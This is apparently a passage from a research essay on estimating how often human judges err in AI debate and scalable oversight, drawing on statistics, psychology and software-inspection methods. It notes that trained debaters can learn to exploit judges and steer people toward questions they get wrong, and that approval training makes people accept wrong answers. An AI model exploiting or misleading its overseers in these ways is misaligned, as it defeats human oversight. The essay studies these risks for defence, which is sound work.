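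The 16% error rate is therefore not an estimate of ε, because it combines lapses of attention, misconceptions, and failures by the debaters that a better judge could not have corrected. Some of the lapses may be close to random, but the misconceptions depend on the question. Judges also differed in skill, and the two best made no mistakes in their 36 debates. Almost all the judges began with no opinion about which answer was right, unlike those in the later experiments.

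### Hard images and rare flaws

Research outside AI oversight has measured some of these patterns on a much larger scale. For the CIFAR-10N dataset, Jiaheng Wei and colleagues (2022) had three people label each of 50,000 small photographs as one of ten kinds of object, such as a cat or a truck. About 17.7% of these individual labels differed from the dataset's original ones.

If such errors were independent and equally likely for every image, 44.2% of the images would have at least one wrong label, and a majority vote would be wrong for at most 8.3%. The actual figures were 40.2% and 9.0%. Fewer images than expected had any errors, but more had several, because some images are hard for everyone. Human error therefore depends on the input even in a task as simple as naming what is in a picture, and the kind of object explains only part of this dependence. Wei and colleagues found that errors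 also varied with the features of images that show the same kind of object.

In visual search, a person's error rate on the same item can depend on what else she sees. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

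Later studies qualified this prevalence effect. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous response, and the effect largely disappeared, which suggested that people had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted in harder searches, such as for weapons in X-rayed bags, even when people could correct themselves. They attributed it mainly to people adopting a stricter standard for saying "yes", which led them to miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

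Evidence from medicine is mixed. A laboratory study of chest images by David Gur and colleagues in 2003 found no significant effect of prevalence. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the regular workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists reviewed the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

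People who review AI output may also miss a larger share of flaws because most of that output is correct. Suppose a developer tests reviewers on a dataset in which half of the items contain an annotated flaw, and the reviewers miss 7% of the flaws. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed in deployment, the developer would expect the reviewers to miss seven of them. If the reviewers behave like the people in Wolfe's first experiment, they will miss 30.

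A single error rate would hide the change. Ignoring false alarms, these reviewers' accuracy rises from 96.5% in the test to 99.7% in deployment, even though the share of flaws they miss more than quadruples. The effect also undermines the bound for carrying an error rate from one distribution to another, which assumed that how often people see a question doesn't affect whether they get it wrong. A developer can't correct for this by reweighting the test results, so the test has to contain flaws about as rarely as the real work does. It therefore needs many more items to include enough flaws.

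It is still unknown whether the effect is as large when people read arguments or code as when they search pictures. None of the oversight experiments tested this by varying the share of wrong answers.

### Judges against a trained opponent

These experiments give good evidence of input-dependent error but very little evidence about adversarial error. The researchers chose the questions, and in most cases the AI systems could not learn which ones a particular judge would get wrong. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4's ordinary answers. Carro and colleagues assigned a statement to each debater and acknowledge that their results concern average-case rather than worst-case robustness. Michael's human debaters tried to win and learned the judge's verdict after each debate, but the dishonest ones may still have missed strategies that a trained AI system would find.

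Samples of this size are also too small to reveal rare weaknesses that a trained debater could exploit. Suppose judges always err on a type of question that makes up one in a thousand questions. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates, and a random sample of 154 questions has an 86% chance of containing none of that type.

A few experiments include an opponent that adapts to the judge. The 2018 digit game was one, but its judge was a classifier. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker model judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Researchers working with human judges have found that training a language model on people's approval can make people accept more of its wrong answers. That training changes how a model answers the questions it receives, but a debater can also influence which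 question the judge has to answer. None of these experiments measured how often people err when an AI system has learned to steer them toward questions they are likely to get wrong.

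## How can the error distribution be estimated?

The experiments on human judges used questions whose answers the researchers believed they knew. Wei Dai raised the problem of questions without known answers, for which Irving suggested comparing ordinary raters with better-resourced teams. Irving also suggested that a developer could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", but he expects to need it for other safety parameters too.

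Raising ε until progress stops measures how much overruling honest arguments can survive, not how often humans err, because ε in Irving's rule is Bob's budget for overruling H. In the earlier example with nine questions, each with a weight of 0.4%, Alice's majority survives any budget below 2%. A developer would therefore stop just short of 2% whether H errs on 0.1% of questions or on 10%. This gives a tolerance, and someone still has to show that H's error rate is below it. The procedure also assumes that the developer can recognise progress. If some of the apparent progress consists of false results that people accept, a higher ε will remove those too, and the developer may mistake this improvement for a loss and lower ε again.

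Comparing raters with a better team measures the raters' error rate only to within the team's own error rate. If raters and team disagree on a share d of the questions, and the team is wrong on a share t, the raters' error rate lies between d − t and d + t. The upper bound is never below t, so a team that errs on 2% of questions can't show that anyone errs on fewer than 2%. Suppose the raters err on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the team on 2%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 6.8% of questions. If the raters also make every mistake the team makes, they disagree on only 3%. Walter and Irwig describe the same problem in medicine, where assuming that a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone compared with her.

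### Counting errors against trusted answers

If trusted answers exist, the developer can draw n questions from μ and count H's errors. When the error rate is ε, the chance of seeing none is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

ε ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing that H errs on at most 0.1% of questions therefore takes about 3,000 questions without a single error. If the sample contains one error, it takes about 4,700, and with two errors about 6,300.

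This bound holds regardless of why H errs or on which questions, so it covers an adversary who placed the errors before the developer drew the sample. But it depends on μ. The three-level debate with ρ = 4 lost its guarantee once H got 0.78% of the final questions wrong. To show that H's error rate is below that limit, H must answer 382 questions sampled from the final questions of such debates without a mistake. If the sample comes from natural questions instead, and debate can make a question up to 50 times as frequent, H must answer about 19,000 without a mistake.

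### Planting flaws

Researchers can obtain trusted answers by planting the flaws themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. It identifies which solutions are flawed and, for most of the datasets, where or how they go wrong. The extended version (2025) explains where the flaws came from. For the mathematical set, GPT-4 inserted an error into each of 95 correct solutions, and the researchers checked the result. For the science set, specialists rewrote deceptive solutions so that a non-expert with web access might still believe them. The medical set consists of exam questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, along with the reasoning it gave, so its flaws were not planted.

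How well people do depends on the kind of flaw. Programmers judging whether code worked were almost always right. In another task, they read arguments that reached the correct verdict on the code but misdescribed its errors. A programmer's account of what was wrong with the argument matched the reference account only 26% of the time, compared with 40% for the best AI model tested. Some of the mismatches may reflect ambiguity, since experts often disagreed about these arguments. A developer who measured only the first task would greatly overestimate the reviewers.

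Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws they used may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained in debate. Software engineers met this problem decades ago. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces defect seeding to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing it. If a tester finds 45 of 50 planted defects and 18 real ones, she seems to find 90% of defects, which would mean that there are 20 real ones and she missed two. But if real defects are harder to notice and she finds only 30% of them, there are 60 and she missed 42. Musa and colleagues argued in 1984 that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones.

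The trusted answers can also be doubtful. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who worked on the question chose the answer in the key, although they spent a median of 29 minutes on each. At that pace, 3,000 questions would take one clinician about 1,450 hours. In another part of the collection, experts judge single sentences, which are about as small as leaf questions. Two reviewers disagreed about whether a sentence was flawed in 16% of cases for Lojban and 20% for surgery. An error bound of 0.1% is hard to interpret on questions where qualified people disagree more than a hundred times as often.

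Knowing about a test may change how people perform in it. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of these questions. The one clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model less often (58% instead of 69%) and with the answer key more often (58% instead of 46%). The other clinicians, who each answered a share of the questions, showed no significant change. If reviewers know that a developer has planted flaws, some may be more sceptical than in ordinary work. When flaws are rare, auditors may instead find it hard to stay attentive, which UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists as an open problem.

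### Inferring errors from agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers, using only the pattern of agreement among several judges. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the method's key assumption as conditional independence, which means that among questions with the same true answer, one judge's response doesn't help predict another's.

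In the simplest case, three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and judge i gives the wrong answer with probability eᵢ whichever answer is correct. Let cᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ, and let Aᵢⱼ be the share of questions on which judges i and j agree. Independence implies that 2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢcⱼ, so

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1)/(2A₂₃ − 1).

If the judges agree on 86%, 77% and 74% of questions, c₁² is 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81. Then c₁ is 0.9 and the first judge errs 5% of the time. The same calculation gives 10% and 20% for the others. (The formula can't distinguish 0.9 from −0.9, so we also have to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

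A fuller model gives each judge one error rate for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and another for questions whose correct answer is "no". With three judges, there are seven unknowns, which are the six error rates and the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The eight possible patterns of answers give seven independent frequencies, just enough to solve for the unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that, under further technical conditions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

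Two judges supply only three independent frequencies, too few to estimate five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations with different rates of disease. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that about 3% of people in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well here.

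The method works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations. In oversight, the two populations might be everyday questions and debate questions, since false claims are probably more common in debates. But the method would then assume that people err equally often on both kinds of question, and the developer is trying to find out whether they do.

Shared blind spots cause a larger problem. Suppose two judges give the same wrong answer on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and each errs independently on 5% of the rest. They disagree on 0.95 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 9.0%, of all questions. A developer who assumes the judges err independently at the same rate e will solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.09025 and conclude that each errs 4.7% of the time, when the true rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%.

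Adding a third judge with the same blind spots doesn't change the estimate, since the three-judge formula also gives 4.7%. The model that assumes independent errors then predicts every pattern of agreement exactly, so the shared errors can't be detected from the data. Four judges would split two against two on 1.29% of questions instead of the predicted 1.22%, but detecting that difference would take more than 100,000 questions. If the blind spots misled 95% of judges instead of all of them, no number of judges would reveal the problem, because a "yes" question that misleads 95% of people produces the same mixture of answers as an ordinary "no" question that 95% of people get right.

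The method groups questions so that the judges' answers look independent within each group, and the developer then treats the groups as the true answers. When judges share a misconception, the groups follow the judges' consensus instead of the truth. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, draws on a 1988 result by Uebersax to show that agreement models understate both kinds of error under widely applicable conditions. He compares the models' estimates with known truth in two cases. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests, and a reference test established who was impaired. In the other, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, and the university's records showed who had.

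| Measurement | Kind of error | True rate | Estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing test | Healthy people judged impaired | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| First hearing test | Impaired people judged healthy | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Asked whether they had ever received a D or F | Bad grades denied | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Asked for their worst grade | Bad grades denied | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The survey gives reason to doubt the suggestion that a verifier could get independent answers by rephrasing a question. Graduates who concealed a bad grade under one wording probably concealed it under the others too, so the model treated their matching answers as true.

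Agreement data can also give estimates too imprecise to be informative. Spencer describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 criminal trials in which both the judge and the jury had reported a verdict, with burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges convicted none of the innocent ones, but the second estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points. Spencer also notes that "error" is ambiguous here, because acquitting a guilty defendant is legally correct if the evidence was insufficient.

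Statisticians have extended these models to cover questions of varying difficulty. One of them, GLAD, gives each judge m an ability αₘ and each question i an ease βᵢ. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, the judge is right with probability

1/(1 + exp(−αₘβᵢ)).

A negative βᵢ represents a misleading question, on which better judges are wrong more often. But a "yes" question with βᵢ = −2 produces the same answers as a "no" question with βᵢ = 2, so agreement alone can't show which questions are misleading. Other models allow the judges' errors to depend on each other directly. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) cautions against relying on such models, and Spencer cites the paper on how hard they are to identify in practice.

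Using AI models as additional judges doesn't provide the missing independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when another kind of automated judge was confidently wrong, language models gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with the 47.9% expected if their errors were independent.

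### Estimating what reviewers missed

Several reviewers who search the same document for flaws produce a different kind of agreement data, because nobody lists the flaws that everyone missed. Biologists face this problem when they count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For two reviewers who find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the corresponding estimate of the total is

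N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

If one reviewer finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the second reviewer has found half of the flaws the first one found. Her 15 should then be half of all the flaws, which gives a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so five remain.

Briand and colleagues describe four versions of this capture-recapture method. The simplest assumes that every inspector has the same chance of finding every defect. The others let that chance vary with the inspector, the defect, or both. Variation between defects corresponds to input-dependent error, and ignoring it can lead to large mistakes. For example, if a document has 30 plain flaws that each reviewer finds with probability 0.8, and 30 subtle ones that each finds with probability 0.1, two reviewers will find an average of 27 flaws each, with 19.5 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 37 flaws, which implies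 that the reviewers missed about three, when they actually missed more than 25.

More reviewers and a better formula improve the estimate. Briand and colleagues recommend a model in which some flaws are easier to find than others, and an estimator called the jackknife. With k reviewers, its simplest form is the number of flaws found plus (k − 1)/k times the number that only one reviewer found. In the example, this gives an estimate of about 42 flaws with two reviewers and 53 with six, still short of 60.

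Briand's team tested these methods on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no model was accurate enough. Estimates can also be too high. If two reviewers specialise in different kinds of flaw, they find few in common, which raises the formula's estimate of how many remain. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* adds that extreme errors in either direction make it unclear whether to trust any particular estimate. No version can count flaws that none of the reviewers is able to see, and an AI system trained on their approval would tend to leave those flaws behind.

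### Separating skill from strictness

A reviewer can miss more flaws because she has become worse at recognising them, or because she now demands more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. Let the hit rate be the share of flawed items she flags and the false-alarm rate the share of sound items she flags. Her sensitivity is

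d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Her bias, or strictness, is the criterion

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Suppose a reviewer catches 93% of flaws and wrongly flags 7% of sound items. Then d′ is about 2.95 and c is zero. Later, when flaws have become rare, she misses 30% of them. If her false alarms have fallen to 0.8%, d′ hasn't changed, but c has risen to 0.95. She can still tell flawed work from sound work as well as before and is only more reluctant to object, so new instructions or incentives might restore her hit rate. If she instead still flags 7% of sound items, d′ has fallen to 2.0, and no change in strictness can restore her earlier performance.

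The same measurements could show how training changes the questions people receive. If d′ is lower on debate questions than on natural ones, the debaters have found questions on which people are worse at telling true from false. If only c differs, people's willingness to accept claims as true has changed.

Calculating either quantity requires knowing the correct answers, and each is an average over the flaws in the test. For example, a reviewer might catch 98% of plain flaws but flag invisible ones no more often than sound work, which she flags 7% of the time. If one flaw in ten is invisible, her overall d′ is about 2.7, even though her sensitivity to the invisible flaws is zero.

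Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, address a similar weakness in overall accuracy. A judge who believes whatever a mostly truthful AI system asserts will usually be right, though she can't tell its lies from its honest answers. They therefore measure how much an AI system gains by defending the truth:

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer).

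Each p is the probability the judge assigns to an answer after hearing the system defend *that* answer, so the two needn't add up to 1. The credulous judge scores zero. A judge who gives true answers 0.8 and false ones 0.6 scores 0.29. The researchers obtain both arguments by instructing a model to defend one answer or the other. The score therefore measures how well a judge copes with a model that was told to defend a false answer, on questions with known answers.

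### Measuring again after each round of training

An error bound measured on the debaters' current questions can fail after a few more rounds of training. Suppose that H errs on only one kind of question, which makes up 0.02% of what the debaters currently ask. A sample of 3,000 questions has a 55% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the developer will correctly report a current error rate of at most 0.1%. But if each round of training raises the odds of such questions by half, because debaters who ask them tend to win, their share will pass 0.1% after about four rounds and reach 1.1% after ten and 40% after twenty.

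Repeating the measurement twenty times, with 3,000 trusted answers each time, requires 60,000 answers. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the twenty is likely to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all twenty bounds hold, the developer needs about 6,000 flawless answers each time, or 120,000 in total.

The developer can save some of this work by reusing old answers. If a type of question has become fifty times as common, the developer can give each old answer of that type fifty times the weight. But a few answers then dominate the estimate. In the worst case, when frequencies have risen by up to fifty times, 3,000 old answers give an estimate only about as precise as 60 new ones would. If the debaters have only just begun to ask a kind of question, there are no old answers to reweight.

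### Searching for the worst questions

A random sample bounds how many questions H gets wrong, but doesn't show whether an opponent could find them. To find that out, the developer has to search for them, by asking experts to look for questions that mislead people or by training an AI system to do so.

A successful search gives a lower bound on the damage an opponent could do. If the searcher can make H err in 30% of debates, an opponent who is at least as good can do the same. But a search that finds nothing gives no upper bound, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places. If there are 10³⁰ possible questions, a search that tries a billion of them tests only one in 10²¹. A random sample supports conclusions about untested questions because every question had a known chance of selection, which is not true of a search.

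For the same reason, a search can't provide an error rate. Half of the programs in the *FindTheFlaws* programming set contain a planted bug, and the researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice. We therefore can't use the set to estimate how often GPT-4 misses bugs in general.

A developer could test the searcher by planting hidden weaknesses in a model judge and counting how many the searcher finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, a later search that finds nothing is more reassuring. But the weaknesses a developer thinks to plant may be easier to find than the ones people really have, just as seeded software defects were easier to find than real ones. Where trusted software limits the questions a debater can reach, the developer can get a firmer guarantee by bounding H's error rate over every choice the debater has left.

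### Checking a model that stands in for people

A model that imitates people can answer far more questions than they can. Its departures from human judgement are also easier to measure than human error, because they are measured against what people say rather than the truth. The bound of 3/n applies here too, so detecting departures at a rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 questions. But raters' random errors can hide departures that rare. If each rater errs at random on 10% of questions, even a model that always gives the majority answer will disagree with a single rater on 10% of questions. The developer therefore has to compare the model with a panel's majority on each question. With eleven raters per question, that requires 33,000 human answers.

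The questions in this comparison have to match those the model will face. Carro and colleagues ran an experiment in which one person and two model judges read a debate and then discussed it. Model judges prompted to start with the correct belief were 84% accurate before the debate and 99% accurate after it. After the discussion, their accuracy was no longer significantly different from the initial 84%. People who started with the correct belief went from 65% to 67% after the debate and 70% after the discussion. A developer who had compared models and people at one stage could not have predicted the gap between them at the next.

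Training makes this mismatch worse because the debaters learn to persuade the model rather than the people it imitates. Suppose the model's answers differ from people's on 0.5% of familiar questions and 10% of unfamiliar ones. Training rewards the debaters for finding unfamiliar questions that the model gets wrong, including some that people would have answered correctly. An estimate of human error doesn't include the mistakes that only the model makes, so the developer also has to compare the model with people on new questions after each round of training.
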